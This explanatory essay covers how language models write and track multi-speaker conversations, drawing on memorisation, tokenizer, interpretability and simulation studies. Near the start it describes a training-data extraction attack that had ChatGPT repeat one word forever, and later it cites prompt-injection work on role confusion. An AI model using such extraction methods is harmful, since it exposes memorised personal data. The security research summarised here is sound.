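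Post-training doesn't remove memorised text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) introduced an attack that asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. As *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) explains, the model usually complied for a while and then began to write something else, which was sometimes training data. The attack made it produce training data 150 times as often as in normal use. The same project extracted gigabytes of training text from open models, including Pythia and GPT-Neo, both trained on the Pile, which includes IRC logs. This work concerned memorisation in general, so it doesn't show what fraction of the recovered text was conversation.

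Models can also reproduce training data without an attack. When Kwon and Zou gave Llama models prompts that mentioned no topic, some of the output degenerated into repeated text, which included working links to personal Facebook and Instagram accounts.

### Usernames in the vocabulary

A username can also appear in the list of tokens that a model uses. To build this list, a program starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Common words end up as one token, while rare words and most usernames remain in pieces. GPT-2 has only about 50,000 tokens, and one of them is " SolidGoldMagikarp", the username of a Redditor who posted prolifically in a forum where members count upwards one number at a time. The name must have been very frequent in the text that OpenAI used to build the vocabulary.

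The same reasoning works for whole datasets. Wettig and colleagues cite work by Jonathan Hayase and others that used a tokenizer's merges to infer the mixture of sources in a private corpus. This evidence has an advantage over generated conversations because the vocabulary doesn't change from run to run. But developers build the vocabulary before they train the model, and they may use different text for each. A username token therefore shows that the name was common in the text used to build the vocabulary, but not that the model trained on any of the person's posts or learned anything about them.

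### Why do recent base models write so much "User" and "Assistant"?

GPT-2 couldn't have learned to imitate ChatGPT conversations, because none existed when it was trained. For newer models, one likely source is the web, where people have posted their exchanges with chatbots since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The crawl behind Olmo 3 runs to the end of 2024, so it could include two years of these transcripts. A filter that gives high scores to chatbot-like text would also tend to keep them.

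The other source is material that developers add deliberately. Ai2 kept instructions and chats out of the first stage of training, then added them during midtraining. About 1.1% of the midtraining mix came from Tülu 3, a collection of example chats made for post-training, and 5% came from Flan, which presents older language tasks as instructions with answers. In a test on an earlier version of the mix, adding this material together with worked examples of reasoning raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7. That is a good reason to include it, even though it makes the base model less purely a predictor of web text.

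Some of the conversations added to the training data have several participants. For the last stage of training, which teaches the model to handle long documents, Ai2 had an earlier model, OLMo 2, write short pieces about terms taken from scientific papers. It used twelve formats, including a debate, a game show, a dinner party, and a dialogue between a professor and a student. If the finished base model writes a dinner party whose guests keep returning to the same technical term, it may have learned this pattern from OLMo 2's pieces rather than from human conversations.

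Chat template tokens in a base model's output can reveal that it was trained on chatbot dialogue, but their absence doesn't rule this out, because developers can remove the template from the training data. Ai2 tried midtraining on chats that kept the template's special tokens, which mark where each turn begins and ends. The resulting base model wrote these tokens constantly, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0, mostly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers among the stray tokens. With the same template written in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. Ai2 decided to remove the template and separate the messages with blank lines.

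When a base model produces special chat tokens, its developers almost certainly trained it on formatted chats, since those tokens are rare in ordinary web text. A model that doesn't produce them may still have been trained on chats, as Olmo 3 was. Its chats had no special tokens or speaker labels, only a blank line between one message and the next. A base model trained this way should therefore answer a bare question about the capital of France more often than an older one, which might continue with a list of questions. After answering, the newer model may also write the user's reply, with no label to show who is speaking.

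For most models, outsiders can't tell which source matters more, because many developers publish the finished model but not its midtraining data. Datasets compiled before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, such as the Pile, contain no ChatGPT transcripts. Among recent releases, Olmo 3 is the most useful exception, because Ai2 has published the model from the end of each training stage. The first-stage version was trained without deliberately added chats, although its data still includes any transcripts that passed the web filter. If that version rarely writes a "User" and an "Assistant" and the midtrained version often does, the added chats are responsible.

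### Does output reveal how much conversation the data contained?

A fluent thread doesn't show that the same thread was in the training data. Carlini and colleagues selected 1,800 GPT-2 outputs because they looked memorised, but confirmed memorisation in only a third of them. Fluency also doesn't show that the developers collected threads on purpose. Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-3 could write plausible code although its developers had not gathered a code dataset. Examples scattered across ordinary web pages were presumably enough, and the same could be true of chat logs.

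The share of forum threads in a model's output can differ from their share in its training data for several reasons, even if the model has learned that data well. If 5% of the output is forum threads, we can't conclude that 5% of the training data was too.

A model given no prompt starts a new document, so how often it starts a given type depends on that type's share of documents, not of text. A perfect model of the Pile would begin a Stack Exchange page about one time in seven and an IRC log about one time in 10,000, even though IRC logs make up about one byte in 114. If researchers let every sample run to its natural end, IRC's share of the sampled text would match its share of the Pile, because the rare log would continue for roughly 160,000 tokens. In practice, researchers stop much earlier. The GPT-2 samples had 256 tokens each, and Kwon and Zou set a limit of 4,096.

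Sampling settings can also hide conversations. Many researchers discard unlikely tokens before drawing one, to keep the text coherent. The program that generated GPT-2's unprompted samples, for example, considered only the 40 most likely tokens at each step. Suppose 8% of documents are chat logs, and each opens with a username. The 8% is divided among thousands of possible first tokens, and perhaps none of them is in the top 40. The program would then never start a chat log, even though the model gave chat logs the right probability.

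The order of the training data also affects what a model writes, so one kind of text can make up a far larger share of the output than of the training data. Instructions and chats were a small part of Olmo 3's data, but they came near the end of training, when a model's habits are easier to change than they are later. The stray chat tokens are an extreme case, because a short extra run of training was enough to make them appear consistently.

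The connection is weaker still for post-trained models. Less than 0.2% of the text that Kwon and Zou collected from GPT-OSS was about law, yet they note that it doesn't necessarily do worse than other models on legal tests. The topics a model writes about unprompted are therefore a poor guide to what it knows, though they can suggest what to look for in its training data. Qwen models wrote so many multiple-choice exam questions that Kwon and Zou suspect heavy use of exam data in training. Their guess is reasonable, but the output doesn't measure how much exam data was used.

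No one appears to have measured yet how often a base model writes a conversation when it has no prompt. GPT-2 wrote 200,000 samples from an empty start, enough to measure this, but the researchers sorted them for signs of memorisation, not by number of speakers. Kwon and Zou have published their samples, so anyone could count the conversations in them. However, their models were post-trained, and one of the 36 openers was "I want to talk about something," which may itself lead a model to write a conversation.

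A better count would not be difficult, because Wettig and colleagues have released their format classifier and it can also run on generated text. Classifying 10,000 samples from the first-stage Olmo 3 model could measure a share of about 8% to within roughly half a percentage point. Running the classifier on the openings of the training documents, cut to the same length as the samples, would show whether conversations are more or less common in the model's output than in its training data.

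## How does the model keep the participants apart?

To continue a chat log well, a model has to keep track of who said what, what each person knows and wants, and who is answering whom. Counting the conversations a model writes would not show whether the people in them stay distinct.

How hard it is to keep participants apart depends on the format. In a two-person script, a line usually answers the one before it, and the listener is always the other person. A forum thread can have hundreds of participants, but its layout often shows which comment a reply belongs under. The 2019 subreddit simulator gave its model that link as an ID number. A chat channel usually has no such links, and two discussions can run at once.

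*APO-DD* (Takada, Okatsu et al., 2026) measured the distance between replies and the messages they answered in 47,500 lines of Ubuntu IRC logs. The distance was at most 11 messages for 90% of replies, 49 for 99% and 241 for 99.9%.

One person can also switch discussions from one line to the next. In a filmed scene described in *Multimodal Conversation Structure Understanding* (2025), Leonard tells Penny to have fun, and she thanks him. She then asks Amy whether she is ready, and Amy says yes. Viewers can see Penny turn towards Amy, but a plain transcript shows only two consecutive lines from Penny, which are meant for different people.

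### Six lines about a hike

Suppose the hikers' channel contains these six messages:

| Line | Speaker | Content | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Priya | Asks if anyone has gas for the stove | – |
| 2 | Dana | Asks if she can bring her dog | – |
| 3 | Oleg | Has a canister in his garage | Line 1 |
| 4 | Priya | Thinks the bus takes dogs on a lead | Line 2 |
| 5 | Dana | Will carry him if he gets tired | Line 4 |
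| 6 | Priya | Asks how heavy it is | Line 3 |

Oleg should send the next message, giving the weight of a gas canister, perhaps 400 grams. If the model links line 6 to the line just above it, Dana will reply instead that the dog weighs nine kilos. Both replies are fluent, and the main clue is a pronoun, since Dana calls the dog "him" while Priya asks about "it". The model could also choose the right speaker but the wrong link, and Oleg would then give the dog's weight as the canister's.

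### How much depends on the speaker labels?

The labels matter a lot when several people talk about the same things. *Voices as Handles* (Xu, Zheng and Harwath, 2026) introduces a test called SpeakerBind, in which two to ten people talk separately to the same assistant. The test mixes their sessions into one history, typically of 138 to 187 turns. One user might have taken up pottery and cooking while others took up different hobbies, so the topic alone doesn't reveal whose hobby is whose. One user then asks which hobbies they themselves practised.

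Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, answered 71.88% of the questions correctly with correct speaker labels and 24.21% without labels. When Xu and colleagues moved the relevant messages to the wrong speakers, accuracy fell to 2.95%, as we would expect if the model credits each fact to whichever name comes before it. Even with correct labels, the model scored about 80% on questions about how one person's situation had changed, but only 56.9% when it had to collect everything a person had said on a topic.

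Text without speaker labels still contains some clues about who is talking. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model, 120 transcripts without names and asked how many people were talking. It was exactly right for about 34% of them and within one person for 72%. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found, across four model architectures, that a passage's style influenced the role the model internally assigned to it more than role tags did.

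### How does a fact stay attached to a name?

At every token, a language model computes activations, which are vectors (long lists of numbers). Researchers can change these activations to see how the output changes. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) used this method on LLaMA and Pythia, two families of base models. Their prompts said that Alice lived in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked where one of them lived.

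They proposed that the model marks each pair with a shared tag, which they call a binding ID. For the kth pair, the activations are approximately

name: f(name) + b(k)

country: g(country) + c(k)

Here f and g represent the words, and b and c represent the tag. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this by swapping the tags while leaving the names and countries unchanged. When they swapped only the countries' tags, LLaMA 30B's accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping only the names' tags had a similar effect. When they swapped both, the tags matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Adding random vectors instead made almost no difference. Moving the names' positions also had little effect, so the tag encodes more than where a name appeared.

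This is strong evidence of binding in base models, although the prompts had only two people and no conversation. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tested from the two families. However, one question-answering task was solved with a different mechanism.

Models use more than one method to keep track of pairs in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine post-trained models with sentences such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". In lists of 20 pairs, the models relied on position for pairs near the beginning and end, but position explained only about 20% of their behaviour for pairs in the middle. There they relied more on a lexical mechanism, which uses the word in the question to find its partner, and a reflexive mechanism, which uses a pointer directly to the answer. A combination of all three mechanisms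 predicted the models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

Word order affects which of these mechanisms can work, because a transformer can only pass information from earlier words to later ones. In a chat log, Oleg's name comes before his message about the canister. On this account, the lexical mechanism can find "canister" given "Oleg", but finding "Oleg" given "canister" needs the reflexive one. The second task is close to what the model has to do after line 6, when it writes the next speaker's name.

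Models can also recall only a limited number of entity-task pairs. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave 30 open models lists of entities with one task each, then asked for one entity's task. They measured the limit as the number of pairs at which recall fell halfway from its single-pair level to chance. One model couldn't reliably recall even a single pair. The others had limits from 3 to 24 (the most the test could measure), with a median of 3 for older models and 16 for newer ones.

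For OLMo 2 7B, the limit was 16 in the base model and after every stage of post-training. Post-training therefore doesn't seem to have created this ability, though models with the same limit can still differ in accuracy below it. Three hikers with five facts each would give the model 15 things to track, one below the limit.

The model also has to update what it associates with each participant as the conversation goes on. If Oleg gives Dana the canister on Friday, the model has to associate it with Dana instead of Oleg. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) found a small circuit in Gemma and Llama models that carries the updated association forward and uses it when a question arrives. The circuit consists of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that fetch information from earlier tokens.

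### What does each speaker know?

People in a conversation can have different information. For example, Dana shouldn't mention a plan that Oleg and Priya made in private, even though the model has read it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studied this in three post-trained models using short stories. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The researchers then asked the models what one of the characters believed a container held.

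The models appear to tag each character, container and drink as first or second in the story. They store the tags for the character and container alongside the drink. When asked a question, they use the matching tags to look back and find the answer.

Prakash and colleagues tested this by copying activations from one story, where the correct answer was tea, into another, where it was coffee. When they copied activations from layers 34 to 52 of Llama 3 70B, the model answered beer, which was wrong for both stories. The copied activations contained a pointer to the first drink, which was beer in the story that received them. Copying from after layer 56 produced tea, so by then the activations contained the drink itself.

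If a story states that Bob can see Carla, a further tag connects what she does to what he knows. All the main tests used stories about which the models had already answered questions correctly, so these tests show how the models succeed but don't measure how often.

### The present speaker and the other speaker

The most direct evidence about two people in a dialogue comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, in which Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a post-trained model from Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions and recorded its activations as it processed them. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral transcripts.

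Next they generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, giving each an emotion independently. An excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant, for example. They could then look for either speaker's emotion during either speaker's turns:

| | During the human's turns | During the assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

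The two sets of present-speaker vectors were very similar, as were the two sets of other-speaker vectors. But the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion were nearly perpendicular. Claude therefore represents "the person talking is sad" differently from "the person they are talking to is sad". The other-speaker vectors also seemed to partly represent how the present speaker might react.

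These representations weren't specific to the human or the assistant, since the same pattern appeared when Sofroniew and colleagues renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2". Claude seems to reuse one pair of representations for whoever is speaking and whoever isn't, and to swap them when the turn changes.

The emotion vectors are also quite local. In a test with eight prompts, the researchers measured them at the end of the user's message and again at the colon after "Assistant". The two sets of readings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11. The reading at the colon predicted the emotion of the reply better (a correlation of 0.87) than the reading at the end of the user's message did (0.59). The colon after "Oleg" in a chat log could work similarly, but the researchers didn't test that.

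A chat room with three participants is harder to explain this way. While Oleg is speaking, Dana and Priya are both "the other speaker", so the model would also need something like the binding tags to tell them apart.

The study also leaves open whether base models make the same distinction. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude with its base model, but they used the vectors from the stories, not the separate ones for present and other speakers. The two models' emotion readings correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, rebuilt the 171 vectors in the base version of Gemma 2 27B. The main axis of these vectors again ran from negative to positive emotions, and it correlated with human ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude.

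Hollowell's study didn't look for separate speaker representations either. Base models plausibly have them, since Claude uses the same representations for speakers who are neither human users nor assistants, and pretraining data contains an enormous number of such speakers. For now, this is an inference from a post-trained model.

### Several speakers or several agents?

The evidence supports the claim that the model represents Dana, Oleg and Priya, but not that it contains three agents, each waiting for a turn. If Oleg were a persistent agent, we would expect some state of his, such as his annoyance with Dana, to stay active while she was speaking.

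Sofroniew and colleagues looked for such a state by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters hid an emotion or talked about something unrelated to it. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the classifier chose the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so the classifier had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

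In each of 16 scenarios, two people felt different emotions. When the text later referred to one of them, the model retrieved that person's emotion, which became active again in the later layers while the other person's stayed low.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, describe something similar in three small models, one of them the base model Pythia-2.8B. A flower might be red in reality but purple in a portrait or in Alice's beliefs. The models tagged each colour with the context it belonged to and retrieved it from the earlier text when needed, instead of keeping it in a permanent slot. They used much the same mechanism for portraits, beliefs and the past.

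This doesn't rule out a lasting state. A transformer keeps information from earlier tokens available to its attention heads, so a record of Oleg does persist throughout the log. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that a character's emotional state could be stored there, or in a form too complicated for their classifier to detect. But a record that the model uses to write Oleg's lines is much less than an agent who keeps thinking while Dana types. If Priya changes the label on line 3 from "Oleg" to "Dana" and runs the model again, Dana will probably be the one with the canister, because nothing about Oleg carries over from the earlier run.

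### When do models lose track?

Dialogue disentanglement is the task of separating interleaved discussions. Language models were initially poor at it. According to Takada and colleagues, GPT-4 performed far worse than smaller specialised systems, but Gemini 2.5 Pro later beat conventional methods by a wide margin with a carefully refined prompt.

The layout of the chat mattered a great deal. On the Ubuntu logs, the best hand-written prompt gave Qwen3.5-9B an average score of 57.5 out of 100 across seven measures. An automatic search raised this to 68.7 by changing only how the messages were presented, so some of the errors came from the format rather than from an inability to follow the discussion. Specialised systems were still better at recovering an entire discussion without any misplaced messages.

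Interruptions can also lead to errors. *Can large language models interpret unstructured chat data on dynamic group decision-making* (2026) had a model analyse chats in which groups chose a restaurant. Two groups accounted for 90.5% of one type of error. In one of them, someone had brought up a different restaurant just as the group was about to decide. The model also tended to interpret people as more cooperative than they were, which makes a reluctant participant harder to distinguish from an enthusiastic one. This is an error in reading the chat, but a model that made it while writing the next message would probably make the speakers too alike.

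Models can also lose track of whom a message is for. Inoue, Lala and colleagues (2025) found that only about 20% of turns in three-person discussions had an explicit addressee, and that GPT-4o identified addressees only slightly better than chance (*An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue*). Mori, Inoue and colleagues (2026) report that newer models using sound and video achieve F1 scores above 0.9 when there is a single identifiable next speaker (*On the Structure of Address in Multi-Party Dialogue*).

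That condition excludes many of the hard cases. In *BEARING* (2026), where models also had to decide whether a remark was for one person or everyone, every method was about 50–60% accurate. People find this difficult too. Three annotators labelled each turn in the discussions that Mori and colleagues studied, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Some remarks may be partly for one person and partly for the whole room, so choosing the wrong listener doesn't always show a flaw in the model.

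A format with explicit replies seems to help, though models may not use it much. *Interaction Theater* (2026) examined a forum-like platform where the participants were AI agents. Only 5% of their comments replied to another comment, and the rest responded directly to a post. Of the direct responses, 56% shared no words with the post, while 27% of replies shared none with the comment they answered. But the agents chose when to reply, so they may have done so mainly when they had something relevant to write.

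### Can training improve speaker tracking?

Developers can train a model specifically to tell speakers apart. *Multi-Party Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey, covers methods such as predicting which message a reply answers, identifying speakers, and giving each role its own vector.

Sun, Qian and Wang (2025), in *Contrastive Speaker-Aware Learning for Multi-party Dialogue Generation with LLMs*, put a speaker tag before every message and trained the model on deliberate mistakes. In some examples, they replaced one person's message with a message from somebody else. The training penalty for such a mistake is

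max(0, m + P(reply | altered chat) − P(reply | real chat))

The penalty is zero only if the real reply is more probable after the real chat than after the altered one by at least the margin m. A second penalty works the same way for replies taken from unrelated conversations. Sun and colleagues report better results than earlier systems on Ubuntu IRC and film dialogue, in automatic and human evaluations.

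The formula is puzzling because, as published, it doesn't explain the gains. It uses the probability of a whole reply, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If 20 tokens have a probability of 0.3 each, the product is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The penalty would then be almost exactly m whether or not the model had detected the swap, so it would barely affect training. The actual program may have used logarithms.

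In *BEARING*, training a 7-billion-parameter model on labelled addressees raised its accuracy by 7.4 percentage points, to about the level of a 27-billion-parameter model without that training. Xu and colleagues left Qwen3.5-9B unchanged and trained a small add-on that turns the sound of each voice into a kind of speaker label. With these labels the model scored 70.40% on SpeakerBind, almost as high as with the correct names.

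One way to keep speakers distinct is to train a separate model for each. *Advancing Multi-Party Dialogue Framework with Speaker-ware Contrastive Learning* (2025) tried this with the six main characters of the sitcom *Friends*. The separate models did significantly worse than one model trained on all the characters together, perhaps because each had far fewer lines to learn from.

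## How closely do the simulated conversations match real ones?

A model can keep Dana, Oleg and Priya distinct and still write an unrealistic conversation between the three hikers. Base models are very good at continuing a real conversation with one plausible message. There is less evidence about whole threads, and it is less favorable, but most of it comes from post-trained models.

### One message at a time

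Kang and colleagues ran the most thorough test of single messages. They cut off real conversations just before one person's message and had models write that message. They compared seven base models (7 to 24 billion parameters) with their post-trained versions. The conversations came from Reddit threads, two sets of chats between people and chatbots (WildChat and LMSYS-Chat), and two sets of dialogues about practical tasks (MultiWOZ and DialOp). For Reddit and each set of chatbot logs, they used 1,024 contexts and had every model write eight continuations of each.

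In one Reddit thread, a player of the game *Team Fortress 2* asks why everyone hates people who play as the pyro, and admits to dying a lot. In their real next comment, the player rambles about switching to other characters when frustrated. A Mistral base model's version of that comment was "Ty, maybe im just disappointed that im not better". The two comments have little in common, but the player could easily have written either. A fair test therefore has to compare many simulated messages with many real ones, instead of checking each simulated message against the real one it stands in for.

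MAUVE is a score from 0 to 1 for how alike two sets of texts are. An embedding model first turns each text into a vector, so that similar texts end up close together. A program then sorts the vectors into clusters and counts what share of the human texts (P) and the model's texts (Q) falls into each. It compares both with a mixture, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, which gives a point with the coordinates

exp(−c · KL(Q‖R)) and exp(−c · KL(P‖R))

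KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The scaling constant c is usually 5. The point traces a curve as λ goes from 0 to 1, and the score is the area under that curve.

Suppose people answer a complaint with advice half the time and sympathy half the time, while a model always gives advice. At λ = 0.5, the mixture is 75% advice and 25% sympathy. The model's divergence from this mixture is 0.29 and the people's is 0.14, so the point is (0.24, 0.49), whereas a perfect match gives (1, 1). The model scores lower because it never offers sympathy, even though all its replies are plausible.

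The table gives the range of scores for the six pairs of models with full results:

| Collection | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.96–0.97 | 0.41–0.90 |
| WildChat | 0.86–0.97 | 0.46–0.87 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 0.82–0.95 | 0.59–0.83 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.62–0.71 | 0.35–0.75 |
| DialOp | 0.46–0.64 | 0.08–0.49 |

On the first three collections, every base model scored between 0.95 and 0.97 except Llama 3.1 8B, which scored lower on the chatbot logs. All the models scored lower on the task dialogues. Smaller samples, which affect MAUVE, may explain part of that drop. Another possible reason is that a simulated user who is booking a table has a list of aims to pursue.

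These scores don't measure whether a reply fits its thread, because the researchers embedded only the replies, not the preceding conversations. Shuffling a base model's replies among the 1,024 Reddit threads would leave the score unchanged, even if the disappointed pyro's reply ended up under a question about cameras.

Perplexity takes the context into account. The post-trained version of Qwen2.5-14B had a perplexity of 2.8 on its own Reddit comments and 32.2 on the real ones, so the real comments were much harder for it to predict. For the base version, the figures were 16.5 and 12.9. Kang and colleagues reasonably describe the base models as close to parity, but all six had a higher perplexity on their own Reddit comments than on the human ones, which suggests that their comments are slightly less predictable than people's.

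### Variety, restraint and an exception

The base models' replies were also more varied. Kang and colleagues used the Vendi score, which estimates how many of a model's eight continuations are effectively different. On Reddit, the score was 6.2 to 6.5 for base models and 3.3 to 5.1 for post-trained ones. The researchers removed exact duplicates before scoring, so the true difference may be larger.

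Post-trained models also stated their preferences too readily. In DialOp, one person has a private list of preferences and plans a trip with another's help. One conversation opened with the helper asking how the other person was. The human and the base model both replied that they were fine. The post-trained model replied that it was good, was in town for the day, and would like somewhere COVID-friendly with outdoor seating.

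In the DialOp test, post-trained simulators expressed 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, roughly three to seven times the human rate of 0.9. Base models expressed 0.9 to 1.2. Some of the excess may come from the counting, which another language model did. Post-trained models tended to copy the wording of the list of preferences, which is easier to spot than the paraphrases base models tended to use.

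Base models aren't always closer to human conversation than post-trained ones. For MultiWOZ, the researchers labelled each message by its function, such as giving information, asking for it or saying thanks. They measured how far the mix of functions differed from the human one, with 0 meaning no difference. The post-trained Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.119 and its base version 0.175, so the post-trained model was closer to people. For sequences of three turns, the two were almost level, at 0.321 and 0.325. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern. Post-training may help here because a MultiWOZ user mostly works through a list of requirements, which post-training teaches models to do.

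### What if a second model chooses the message?

Kang and colleagues also tested combining the two kinds of model, which they call tandem modelling. A base model drafts several messages, and a post-trained model selects one. The selector has to copy its choice word for word, so it can't rewrite the message in its own style. In one version, the selector first plans what the person would want to do next. In the other, it checks the drafts in order and takes the first that meets every criterion.

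Having a selector choose among several drafts should be an efficient way to remove bad messages. If one draft in ten is off topic and the drafts are independent, the chance that all five are off topic is 1 in 100,000. But the selector also favors certain kinds of messages. On Reddit, with drafts from Mistral's base model, adding the selector lowered the Vendi score, which measures variety, from 6.2 to 5.4, and the MAUVE score, which measures similarity to real text, from 0.97 to 0.93.

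The tandem came closest to people on the functions of MultiWOZ messages, with a difference of 0.088 for single messages and 0.280 for sequences of three. Kang and colleagues consider it the best method overall, but its MAUVE scores on the same dialogues are erratic. Adding the selector raised the score of Mistral's base model from 0.67 to 0.87 but lowered that of Qwen3-14B's base model from 0.71 to 0.40. When the post-trained Qwen3-14B both wrote the drafts and chose among them, the score was only 0.10, so a selector can't make up for poor drafts.

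### Do base models also predict what people choose?

The same advantage appears outside conversation. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, a dataset of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. In one experiment, people saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key for an English word and another for a non-word. A model is given the transcript up to a response and scored on how much probability it assigns to the key the person pressed.

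Base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families beat their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average difference, in standard deviations, was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason step by step. It has also grown with each generation of Qwen's instruction-following models:

| Generation | Gap between base and post-trained |
|---|---|
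| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The gap grew over these generations while base models kept improving. But even 0.16 is a small effect by the usual conventions, and the gap varies with the task. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* gives averages of 0.18 for experiments on language and 0.06 for economic games.

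Overconfidence doesn't fully explain why post-trained models predict people less well than base models. If it did, their most likely answer would match the human one as often as the base model's does, but Binz and colleagues found that it matched less often. Extra training doesn't necessarily make a model worse at predicting people. Centaur, a model trained further on human choices from an earlier version of the dataset, also predicted people better in experiments it had not been trained on.

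Telling a model a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details made almost no difference to how well it predicted that person's choices. We'd expect this if such details leave as much open as the description of the retired teacher in Ohio does. It also suggests that a few facts may not be enough to simulate a particular person like Dana.

### Can people tell a generated thread from a real one?

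Experiments with whole threads have mostly used post-trained models, so they are only indirect evidence about base models. *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) showed people a Reddit post with two threads side by side and asked which one humans had written. The 203 participants made 1,205 judgements, and 39% of the judgements were wrong. Participants picked the human thread 66% of the time when the other came from GPT-4o, which is post-trained, and 56% when it came from Llama 3 70B. The paper doesn't specify which version of Llama, but the model had to follow a page of instructions, so it was probably post-trained too.

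The test made the task easier for the models in some ways. Each generated thread kept the real one's reply structure and usernames, and the models aimed for the same comment lengths. The instructions also called for typos, few emojis and no explicit agreement with other users. Still, some of the most successful judges said they recognised the AI threads by how much everyone agreed. Others cited comment length, although real and generated comments were about equally long.

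Someone choosing between two threads by flipping a coin would be wrong 50% of the time, so 50% is a better standard for judging the 39% than the one Bouleimen and colleagues use, a 30% threshold often associated with the Turing test. Only the Llama threads came near 50%.

A model could even reach 50% without being realistic. Kang and colleagues point out that it could learn what judges consider typical of humans and write only that. Real people also write odd comments, which judges would mistake for the model's. In another study, judges took a GPT model for the human 70% of the time. Kang and colleagues argue that those judges could tell the two apart quite well but had the labels the wrong way round.

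Software can also detect differences that readers miss. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), a classifier was at least 85% accurate at separating AI replies from human ones on Twitter/X, Bluesky and Reddit. Replies from models without instruction tuning were the hardest to detect, which matches the results for single messages.

### All at once or one message at a time?

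A model can write a thread in one pass or build it up in steps. Balog, Radlinski and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in *Towards Realistic Synthetic User-Generated Content*, using a post-trained version of Google's PaLM 2 and threads from 250 subreddits. When the model wrote threads in one pass, with two real threads as examples, 66% had a valid structure, meaning that every reply answered a post that already existed. Without examples, fewer than 1% did. When the model first wrote an outline with a short summary of each post, then wrote the posts one by one, 95% of the threads were valid.

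Valid threads weren't necessarily realistic. The generated ones had about nine posts on average, while the real ones had about 15. Their MAUVE scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.38, though one set of real threads scored only 0.51 against another. (Balog and colleagues used a different embedding model and whole threads, so these numbers aren't comparable with the 0.95 to 0.97 for single comments.)

MAUVE also can't detect posts in the wrong order, so the researchers had a language model judge whether short chains of replies made sense. It accepted 97% of the real chains. Training the simulating model on outlines of real threads brought its MAUVE scores closest to the real ones, but lowered the share of its chains that made sense to about 86%. Without that training, at least 96% made sense, but the MAUVE scores were lower.

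Penzo, Guerini and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop the Multi-Party!*, tested four small post-trained models on debates with four to six speakers and 15 messages. They generated 102,600 conversations for each model and method, then checked whether each one met all the requirements, such as the right number of speakers on each side:

| Model | In one pass | Turn by turn |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 78% |
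| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 67% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.04% | 19% |
| Ministral 8B | 4% | 0.9% |

Generating conversations turn by turn instead of in one pass made three of the four models much better at meeting the requirements. But two annotators who rated 96 of the valid conversations from Qwen and Llama found neither method consistently better, and the one-pass conversations scored slightly higher for naturalness.

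Penzo and colleagues also compared the structure of the debates with that of 13,714 real conversations of the same size from Ubuntu IRC. The simulated speakers addressed more of the other participants and had more back-and-forth exchanges than the real ones. Simulated people may be too attentive to one another, but people arguing about the death penalty may well interact more than people solving a computer problem.

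Generating a conversation one message at a time rather than all at once matters less for a base model continuing a plain chat log. If the software stops the model after every message and restarts it with the same text, the model's predictions don't change, so both methods give the same distribution of conversations. The gains that Penzo and colleagues found must come from what they changed between turns, such as asking separately for the speaker, the addressee and the message.

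### Why is a thread harder than a single message?

The base models that scored well on Reddit were always replying to messages written by people. Even the three-turn sequences from MultiWOZ contained only one generated message. Psych-201 has the same limitation, because a model predicts each choice given the participant's real earlier choices. In Priya's log, by contrast, after a dozen lines the model is mostly replying to messages it generated itself.

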